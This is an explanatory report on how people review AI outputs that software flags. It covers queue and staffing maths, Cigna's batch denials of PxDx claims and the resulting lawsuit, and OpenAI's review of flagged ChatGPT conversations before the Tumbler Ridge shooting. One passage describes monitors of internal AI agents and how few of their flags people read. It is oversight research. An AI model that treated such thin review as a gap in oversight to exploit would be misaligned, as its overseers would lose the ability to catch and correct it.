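# Time pressure and representation in human review of flagged AI outputs

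## How flagged AI outputs reach human reviewers

Companies that run large-scale AI systems cannot pay people to read everything the systems produce. Many use software to scan the outputs and flag a small share as doubtful or harmful. The software sends some of these to employees or contractors, who confirm or dismiss the flag. Chatbot companies do this with conversations, social media platforms with posts, and insurers with claims. How well this works depends a good deal on how long reviewers can spend on each item and on who the reviewers are.

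A flagged output is any output of an AI system (a text, a score, a match, a recommended decision) that software, a user or a rule has marked for a person to check. Flagged outputs that await a human decision make up a review queue. An item's waiting time runs from when it enters the queue until a reviewer opens it, and its review time is how long the reviewer then spends on it.

### The path of an item

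Flags come from software and from people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement on how the company handles violent uses of ChatGPT, lists the software tools: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Users and outside parties can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

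The fullest account of the next stage comes from Facebook. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator the company built to plan its review staffing. Every user report and every classifier hit creates a "job". Two users who report the same post create two jobs, so the workload can exceed the number of doubtful posts. Software sorts the jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation. A reviewer who opens a job can mark it benign, pass it to someone else or take action, such as removing the post. If nobody on a queue reads the language, the job moves to another queue. If a video needs repeated checks, its job is paused and comes back later. Facebook's usual measure of speed, turnaround time, runs from when a job enters the queue to the final decision, so it includes both waiting and review time.

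At OpenAI, the first reviewer of a flagged conversation can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it to a higher level of review. A limited subset of conversations with signs of serious real-world harm gets a longer investigation against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Most actions are milder, such as a warning, a block on sharing or the loss of an account. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the company's hosted AI models, authorised employees can confirm or correct the software's classification, but customers Microsoft has approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from human review.

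Notice and appeal are the last steps, and companies promise less about them. OpenAI writes that it "may notify" the user with details and reasons, that it may reassess a decision on appeal, and that it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users of its chatbot Claude to a form they can open only while logged in to the banned account. The company's Safeguards team reviews these appeals and, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, also designs the detection systems. For July to December 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Appeals equaled about 3% of bans, and reversals about 4% of appeals. The reversal rate is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong, since most banned users never appealed. In the first half of 2026, the company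 banned 11.4 million accounts.

Human reviewers may never see a flagged output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what AI companies have published about monitoring their own internal AI agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after other software has filtered and summarised the rest. The report also splits the delay before a problem gets fixed into the time from activity to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person opened it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another 2.5 hours.

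### Flagged texts and predictions that are flags

A chatbot's output is separate from the flag that a classifier attaches to it. The reviewer sees the flagged text, usually with some of the surrounding conversation, and decides whether it breaks a rule. The text has normally reached the user by then, so if it was harmful, time in the queue delays the company's response.

Reviewing an insurance claim marked for denial differs from reviewing offending text, because the flag is itself the prediction to be checked. Somebody has to fetch and read the medical file or the terms of the policy to see whether the prediction fits the facts. Confirming the flag denies the claim, so a reviewer who signs after seeing only the mark denies it on the prediction alone.

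Social media moderation shares features with both the claim and the chatbot examples. A person wrote the post, so the AI output under review is the classifier's verdict on it, as with the claim. But the reviewer can see the post, as with the chatbot's text.

In either situation, software also decides what people see. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the common practice as a rule with two thresholds. A model estimates how harmful each post is, and the platform removes posts above the upper threshold without review, leaves up those below the lower threshold, and sends only the rest to reviewers. This directs reviewers to borderline items, but the model's most confident mistakes never reach them. Those mistakes also stay out of the training data, because the model learns only from reviewed items, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling.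 They also object that fixed thresholds ignore how uncertain each score is, which can differ greatly between posts with the same average score, and how many posts are waiting or reviewers are working. The same reasoning applies to insurance, where, they note, a model may wrongly reject a valid claim.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

The basic staffing sum is short:

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{flags per day} \times \text{review time}}{\text{productive time per reviewer per day}}$$

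Makhijani and colleagues estimate productive time by subtracting periods of inactivity, such as those with no mouse or keyboard movement, from the working day.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. (This rate is plausible, since hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020.) A classifier catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, a total of 10,890. Flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%.

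The classifier in this example is reasonably accurate, but its precision is low because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, even a 1% error rate on harmless outputs produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs and still caught 900 harmful ones, precision would rise to about 47%. In practice, a stricter setting would usually miss some of those 900.

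If reviewers work six productive hours a day, spending one minute per item requires 31 reviewers, and spending ten minutes requires 303. Real review times cover this range and more; Facebook's run from a few seconds to many minutes. A company that has budgeted for 31 reviewers and then decides that each item deserves ten minutes can either review only about one flag in ten or keep reviewing every flag for about a minute.

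*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, calculates a coverage ratio by dividing the available reviewer time by the time needed to review every output at the depth the institution requires. When the ratio falls below one, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and either way reviewers are less likely to catch errors. If the shortfall persists, the paper argues, oversight becomes nominal, meaning that a person signs off but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result.

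### Why waits grow steeply near full load

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* illustrates this with a supermarket. If 100 customers arrive each hour and stay an average of half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. In the example above, if items spend an average of two days between flag and decision, about 21,800 are open at any time. An outsider who knows the average number of open items and the average daily arrivals can also use the law to calculate the average delay without timing individual cases.

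The derivation in *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, a textbook chapter hosted by MIT, depends on the long-run averages existing. In an overloaded queue they don't. With 30 reviewers instead of 31, the team in the example clears 10,800 items a day against 10,890 arrivals, and the backlog grows by 90 a day for as long as nothing changes. Pistillo and colleagues give a starker case: an incident that raised 5,000 flags, at Anthropic's pace of about 50 human reviews a week, would take nearly two years to clear. (They add that a company could plausibly speed up in an emergency.)

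A team with slightly more capacity than work still builds up a queue, because flags arrive in clumps and some take much longer than others. A reviewer who sits idle at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the rush at eleven. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gives the average waiting time as a product:

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times s$$

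Here $\rho$ is the load, meaning the share of the team's capacity that the incoming work takes up. The term $c^2$ measures how unevenly review times are spread around their average, and $s$ is the time the team as a whole needs for one average item. The first factor does the damage. It equals 1 at half load and 9 at 90%, and it has no upper limit as the load approaches 100%. For a queue with a single reviewer, and review times of moderate spread ($c^2 = 1$), the formula gives these waits:

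| Load | First factor | Average wait at 1 minute per item | Average wait at 10 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 19 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 | about 1.7 hours | 16.5 hours |

Facebook's simulator showed the same pattern when Makhijani and colleagues tested a plan to move one queue to reviewers in Texas. Reviewer hours stayed at 1,660 while the work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, raising the load from 96.4% to 99.6%. With about 3% more work, average turnaround increased sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The example is small and simulated, and the researchers don't rely on the textbook formula for the real system, where arrivals change over time and capacity doesn't always match them.

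At the same load, items wait less when more reviewers share a queue. The 31 reviewers in the example are busy almost 98% of the time, yet if any of them can take any item, the formula puts the average wait at under a minute and a half. With one equally busy reviewer on a queue for a less common language, items would wait about 40 minutes. Routing items to people who understand them therefore lengthens waits, unless the platform gives small queues proportionally more spare capacity.

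Congestion may also change what reviewers do once they open an item. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who can guess from surface signs how likely an item is to contain an error, and who checks only when that probability exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, $\kappa$ the reviewer's skill at finding errors and $K$ the loss from an error that escapes. In a busy queue $\theta$ rises, because each minute on one item delays all the others, and the threshold rises with it. In their numerical example risky items become more common, the queue fills, and the threshold moves from about 11% to about 33%. An item with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would have had a check before and now passes without one. This is a result about an idealised reviewer who weighs costs correctly, not a measurement of anybody.

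Some field evidence points the same way, though it comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company after management had told staff to double their output with AI. As code changes came in faster than reviewers could handle them, the share of merged changes that had received a substantive human review fell from about 48% to about 21%. The company's overall turnaround recovered, but the slowest tenth of changes that received substantive review still took 73 hours or more, compared with about 63 before the increase. Anyone tracking only overall turnaround would have concluded that the bottleneck was gone. The data are observational, so other developments at the company may have contributed.

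### Misses, wrongful actions and automation bias

A miss is a harmful or wrong output that is never flagged, or that is flagged and then wrongly dismissed. A wrongful action is a penalty, denial or removal that follows when a reviewer confirms a mistaken flag.

In the worked example, the classifier produces 100 misses before review begins. Suppose reviewers are right about 95% of the correct flags and 95% of the mistaken ones. They wrongly dismiss 45 of the 900 correct flags, which brings the misses to 145, and wrongly confirm about 500 of the 9,990 mistaken flags. About 37% of the roughly 1,355 resulting actions therefore affect someone who did nothing wrong. The share is this high because most flags are mistaken, which is also why a single accuracy figure for reviewers is not very informative. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time but would let through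 all 900 harmful outputs that were flagged.

The two errors also differ in who can notice them. The target of a wrongful action may learn of it and complain. With a miss, there is often nobody to appeal, and if the item was never flagged, it doesn't appear in the review records.

Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. In a claims queue, a reviewer with this bias may sign a denial that the file does not support. The reviewer can also miss a problem by accepting the software's low-risk score. Bartolucci and Vivo distinguish their mechanism from automation bias. Their reviewer is unbiased and skips checks because time is scarce, although they cite earlier research that found more complacency towards automation under heavy load. The two mechanisms look the same in the record, which contains only a confirmed flag. But more staff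 would help the hurried reviewer and might do nothing for one who has come to trust the score.

### Three parts of representation

Representation is how well the reviewers together cover the languages, cultural knowledge and group experience that the material requires, and how much weight each view carries. Assessing these separately is useful because a company can do well on one and badly on another.

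Competence is whether the reviewer can understand the item: the language, the slang, the local politics, and for an insurance claim the medicine. Facebook's system handles this through "skills" that make a reviewer eligible for some jobs and not for others. Bartolucci and Vivo's model helps to show why time cannot stand in for competence. They write the probability that an error survives $r$ hours of review as

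$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa r}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability with no review and $p_\infty$ a floor that no amount of looking gets below. A reviewer who can't read the language plausibly has a low $\kappa$ and a high floor. Ten minutes would then buy such a reviewer little more than one minute does.

Composition means the reviewers' age, sex, ethnicity, religion and region, and whether they have been targeted by the kind of material they judge. Routing flagged outputs by language does not account for these differences, because two people fluent in the same language can still disagree about whether a joke is a threat.

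When several people review the same item, the organisation has to decide how much weight to give each judgment. If 10% of reviewers share the background of the group that a post targets, and three reviewers drawn at random vote on each post, at least one of the three will have that background in about 27% of cases, but such reviewers will form the majority in fewer than 3%. Hiring can raise the 10%, but under a majority rule, one reviewer who sees what the other two do not will still be outvoted. Some systems give reviewers different weights. Makhijani and colleagues mention CLARA, a Facebook tool that combines reviewers' verdicts using estimates, based on past decisions, of how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake. Whether such a method helps a minority view depends on how it defines the correct answer. If the standard is agreement with the other reviewers, a person who is regularly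 right against the majority will be rated unreliable and given less weight.

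## Cigna's batch review of claims flagged for denial

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has for more than a decade used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to flag claims it may refuse to pay. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that company doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied this way. Several lawsuits followed. Cigna disputes the figure, and the court in the main California case has not yet considered whether it is accurate.

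### From billing code to denial letter

The accounts of Cigna and its former employees agree on most of the process:

1. A doctor or laboratory treats the patient and then bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the pair on a list of procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses.
3. If the pair is on the list, Cigna can pay without anyone looking at the claim.
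4. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs off on the denial.
6. Cigna sends the patient a letter explaining that the treatment was "not medically necessary".

Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records and approved denials in batches with an electronic signature. Two former Cigna doctors added that the claims did not even include the patient's race and gender. Cigna says its doctors did review the claims.

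PxDx appears to be a lookup list, and Cigna denies that it is even an "algorithm". This matters little for the human review, because a doctor who signs without checking will pass on an error from a lookup list as readily as one from a neural network.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna created it because refusing a claim for a cheap test cost more than paying it. Normally a nurse screens a doubtful claim and a medical director then reviews it. Former executives estimated that processing a denial cost up to a few hundred dollars.

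A 2014 company presentation shows how PxDx changed that calculation. Cigna was considering whether to add a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, and later did. It had been paying every claim for the test, and it estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims individually would have cost about $3.6 million, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on them.

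### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022. Its reporters had seen an internal spreadsheet that listed medical directors by name and gave the number of cases each had handled in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these numbers were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Medical directors received a scorecard like this every month.

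The work was spread very unevenly. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another handled more than 80,000, and a third denied more than 63,000. If all the figures cover the same two months, these three doctors account for most of the total.

ProPublica also attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents, but does not explain how Cigna timed the reviews. A former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit" and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, a sixth of the reported average. Both figures could be right, since a doctor might click through most batches and pause over a few claims. But the doctor's estimate is one anonymous person's recollection and can't confirm the average.

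Taken at face value, the figures imply

$$300{,}000 \times 1.2 \text{ seconds} = 360{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ hours}$$

of doctors' time over two months. At six productive hours a day and about 40 working days, that is less than half of one doctor's job. If Cigna had wanted five minutes on each claim, it would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 104 doctors. Muney made the same point without the numbers when he told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

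### What an average can and cannot show

An average can hide a lot of variation, so it is worth asking how many claims could have had a proper look. If the average is 1.2 seconds, then

$$\text{share of claims given at least } t \text{ seconds} \leq \frac{1.2}{t}$$

because a larger share would push the average above 1.2 by itself. At most 2% of the claims, or 6,000 of 300,000, can have had a full minute. At most 0.4%, or 1,200, can have had five minutes. Even these ceilings assume that the doctors spent no time at all on the rest. So if the figure is accurate, the doctors cannot have read the patient's file in more than a small fraction of cases.

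The average review time does not show how many of the denials were wrong. If a patient's plan covers a test only for certain conditions and the patient has none of them, a doctor who spent ten minutes with the file would also deny the claim. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to review a random sample of PxDx denials again with the medical records.

It would also help to know how often medical directors refused to confirm a flag. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial, and its spreadsheet doesn't count the cases where a doctor disagreed with a flag. If doctors almost never sent a flagged claim back for payment, either nearly all the flags were correct or the doctors weren't checking them. Re-reviewing a sample of the flagged claims could show which.

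An outside reviewer found that the one denial ProPublica followed to the end was a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although patients normally learn of a deficiency from a test. Seven months after the test, the outside reviewer looked at his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

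More review time might not have prevented this. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still reached the wrong answer, apparently because the criterion was flawed. A slower first review would help when the file contains something the billing codes leave out, but it would help less when the reviewer has the facts and applies a bad rule to them.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". It also said that the review takes place after treatment and so "does not result in any denials of care".

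In its motion to dismiss the California case, Cigna (2024) described PxDx as a check on whether a patient's plan covers a treatment, and cited Muney's explanation that the system let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) acknowledged using PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments", and also to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

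Cigna's fullest defence is in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. They argued that review could be efficient because the medical thinking had already gone into the coverage policies, which Cigna bases on peer-reviewed research. They also said that denial letters gave the reason and explained how to appeal, and that medical directors would reverse a denial if the patient or provider showed that the service was necessary. Patients who used doctors in Cigna's network, they said, should mostly not have received a bill for the unpaid amount.

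Cigna's defence is partly persuasive, because a well-made coverage policy can settle many simple claims, and checking two codes against it needn't take long. But 1.2 seconds is short even for reading two codes and a policy, so the defence depends heavily on the figure being wrong. Muney also told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which is hard to reconcile with the account from Cigna's lawyers.

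The point about treatment is true of a single test but weaker for a course of treatment, because a patient short of money might stop after the first denials. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that Cigna denied four successive spinal injections for neck pain. He says he continued because of the pain, and that the charges for the first two came to $5,014.80.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

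Suzanne Kisting-Leung and others sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The current version of their complaint, Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), has six plaintiffs and relies heavily on ProPublica's reporting. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefit plans, it claims that Cigna withheld benefits it owed and breached its fiduciary duty to run the plans in the members' interest. It also claims that Cigna broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws.

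Cigna asked the court to dismiss the entire case. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted the request in part and denied it in part (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so Drozd made no finding on whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim.

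| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed under ERISA | Dismissed for all six | The plaintiffs did not identify plan terms that entitled them to the benefits |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA | Survived for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas | The plans promised a decision by a medical director |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas | State law reserves such denials for licensed clinicians |

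The plaintiffs based their fiduciary claim on the wording of Cigna's policies, which they said promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors were the ones using PxDx, as the plaintiffs had acknowledged in their complaint. Drozd rejected this argument. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the standard of interpretation most generous to Cigna.

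Drozd used similar reasoning for the state claim. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors averaging 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state law. Drozd disagreed because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and this one limits the kind of policy an insurer can sell.

Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lost both PxDx claims for a different reason. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but had no evidence for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider difficulty: insurers, which hold the records, sometimes deny that an algorithm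 handled a claim, and patients struggle to prove otherwise.

Rentsch, by contrast, alleged that a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, and Drozd held that this notice made his state claim too late. Rentsch says he learned what PxDx was only from the 2023 article, and the name alone would not have told him that PxDx denials may have had almost no human review. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on actual knowledge, which a mention in a letter didn't establish. Cigna has since denied sending him the letter.

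The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint again, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses. The parties are sharing this work with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. The filing names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, leaving Dababneh as the only one with a state claim.

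The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them represent other Cigna members. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents may show how long doctors took and what they had on their screens. The case may give less attention to whether the denials were medically right, since the surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions.

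### How many people appeal

Cigna's defence relies partly on appeals, so it matters how many people use them. Clarkson Law Firm alleges in the complaint that Cigna knows only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal a denied claim. For this figure, the firm cites a brief by KFF, a health policy research organisation, on denials and appeals in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans in 2021. People buy those plans for themselves, whereas the plaintiffs had cover through employers. The figure also isn't specific to PxDx and isn't evidence of what Cigna knew. Cigna denies the allegation.

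ProPublica found a more relevant number in a Cigna document, in which the company estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. That is 25 times the complaint's figure of 0.2%, though it is a forecast. Out of 300,000 denials, people would appeal 600 at the complaint's rate and 15,000 at Cigna's, which would still leave 285,000 that no one would look at again.

Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients will "grumble but still write a check". PxDx concentrates on bills of a few hundred dollars, which many people would rather pay than fight over. Cigna cites this low cost in its defence, but it is also a reason wrongful denials may go unchallenged. Patients who do appeal are unlikely to be typical. Van Terheyden, for example, had medical training and was willing to go through two rounds.

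### What American law requires of the reviewer

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The California rule at issue in *Kisting-Leung*, section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The rule sets no minimum review time and does not mention opening the patient's file.

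The US District Court for the Eastern District of California nevertheless treated a review time of 1.2 seconds as a sign that no clinician had decided the claims. The ruling makes review time useful as evidence but gives insurers and patients no threshold for how long a review must take. Judge Drozd did not need to consider whether 30 seconds would be enough, or whether a doctor may rely on billing codes alone when the coverage policy is clear. European judges face a similar problem when they decide whether a person was genuinely involved in an automated decision.

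California went further with SB 1120, a 2024 statute that took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's clinical history. This would be hard to do from two codes alone, so the statute comes close to requiring the clinician to open the patient's file. It sets no minimum review time, and it took effect after the PxDx denials in ProPublica's figures.

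Other rules describe the quality of a review. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply. For group plans that employers buy, Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. The state's insurance regulator said a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's matches would have difficulty meeting that standard. Jones and the Maryland regulator were responding to a reporter's description of PxDx and had not investigated it themselves.

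The surviving ERISA claim has a narrower basis than any of these rules because it rests on a promise in the plan documents. If a plan's documents did not mention medical directors, its members could not make the same argument and would need a state rule or some other part of ERISA to challenge a batch denial.

A regulator could easily check a minimum review time, but a doctor could meet it without reading anything by leaving the claim open on the screen. A duty to consider the patient's history is closer to what a patient needs from the review. To enforce that duty, a regulator would need records of which documents the doctor opened, how long each was open, and how often the doctor overruled the software.

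## Review of flagged ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI

In the OpenAI case that has drawn the most attention, employees did look at what the software had flagged, whereas the lawsuits against Cigna are about whether its doctors looked at the claims at all. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell them. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI, which disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made the decision.

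### The stages of review

OpenAI described the process most fully in its community safety post of 28 April 2026. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, journalists were already asking the company about seven new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families, which became public the next day. OpenAI's post describes the process as it stood that spring, and parts of that process had changed since June 2025.

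1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour for signs of a violation.

OpenAI has people review flagged conversations because software can detect a worrying signal but fail to identify the user's intent. A novelist and a person planning an attack may type similar sentences. Telling them apart often requires reading what they wrote the week before, which takes longer than reading the flagged message.

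Each outcome has its own test:

| Outcome | Test | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A serious enough breach of the usage policies | The user |
| Police report | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |
| Alert to parents | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs | The parents |
| Alert to a Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | An adult the user has chosen |

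OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to the police is much higher than its threshold for a ban. A user can easily meet only the lower one, in which case OpenAI closes the account and tells nobody else. This does little to stop someone who is set on violence and can open another account, although the company says it also tries to find and ban a user's other accounts.

### Alerts about self-harm

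Conversations about self-harm follow a separate route. In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which include alerts to parents. The controls don't let parents read their teenager's conversations, and an alert contains only the information a parent needs to help the teenager.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, extends the idea to adults. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to get in touch first. A small, specially trained team reviews the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but no quotations from the chat.

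A person reviews each of these notifications before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under one hour. OpenAI gives no figure for how often it meets this target. The hour presumably includes time in the queue, since a quick review is of little use if the alert has already waited all night.

A target like this requires spare staff. Suppose that one reviewer is on duty, alerts arrive at random, and reviews take $s$ = 10 minutes on average. If review times follow an exponential distribution (a common assumption in queueing theory, with many short reviews and a few long ones), the share of alerts that take longer than $t$ from arrival to decision is

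$$P(T > t) = e^{-(1-\rho)\,t/s}$$

where $\rho$ is again the load. A reviewer who is busy 83% of the time would take an hour on average, and about 37% of alerts would take longer. To finish 95% of them within the hour, the reviewer would have to be idle about half the time. A larger team sharing one queue could manage with less slack.

A mistaken alert also does less harm than mistakenly involving the police. The user has chosen the recipient and is told beforehand that a message may be sent, and the usual result of a mistake is an awkward phone call. OpenAI can therefore act quickly on weaker evidence than it would want before sending the police to someone's home.

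### The Tumbler Ridge decision

Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The software flagged the account and sent it to human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the company should refer the account to the police.

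OpenAI decided that she had broken its policies and banned her. O'Leary wrote that, on the second question, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first public statement gave the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

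According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case. Some read the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but management decided against it. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a magazine report that the banned account had discussed an attack on a famous real shopping mall. If that is right, the conversations did contain a target, though someone might also choose a famous mall for a fantasy.

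Van Rootselaar soon moved to a second account, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after her name became public.

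In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine the referral criteria. Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

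O'Leary did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before the shooting, re-reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have identified this one. OpenAI had received a request by March to re-examine earlier flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Fortune (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user.

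### The lawsuits and OpenAI's denials

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026. In September, 30 people who had been at the school during the shooting filed their own complaints, and the province then sued too. By November OpenAI faced 41 suits, all in federal court in California, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the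 decision and that Altman ratified it. She makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that she believes it but does not know it first-hand.

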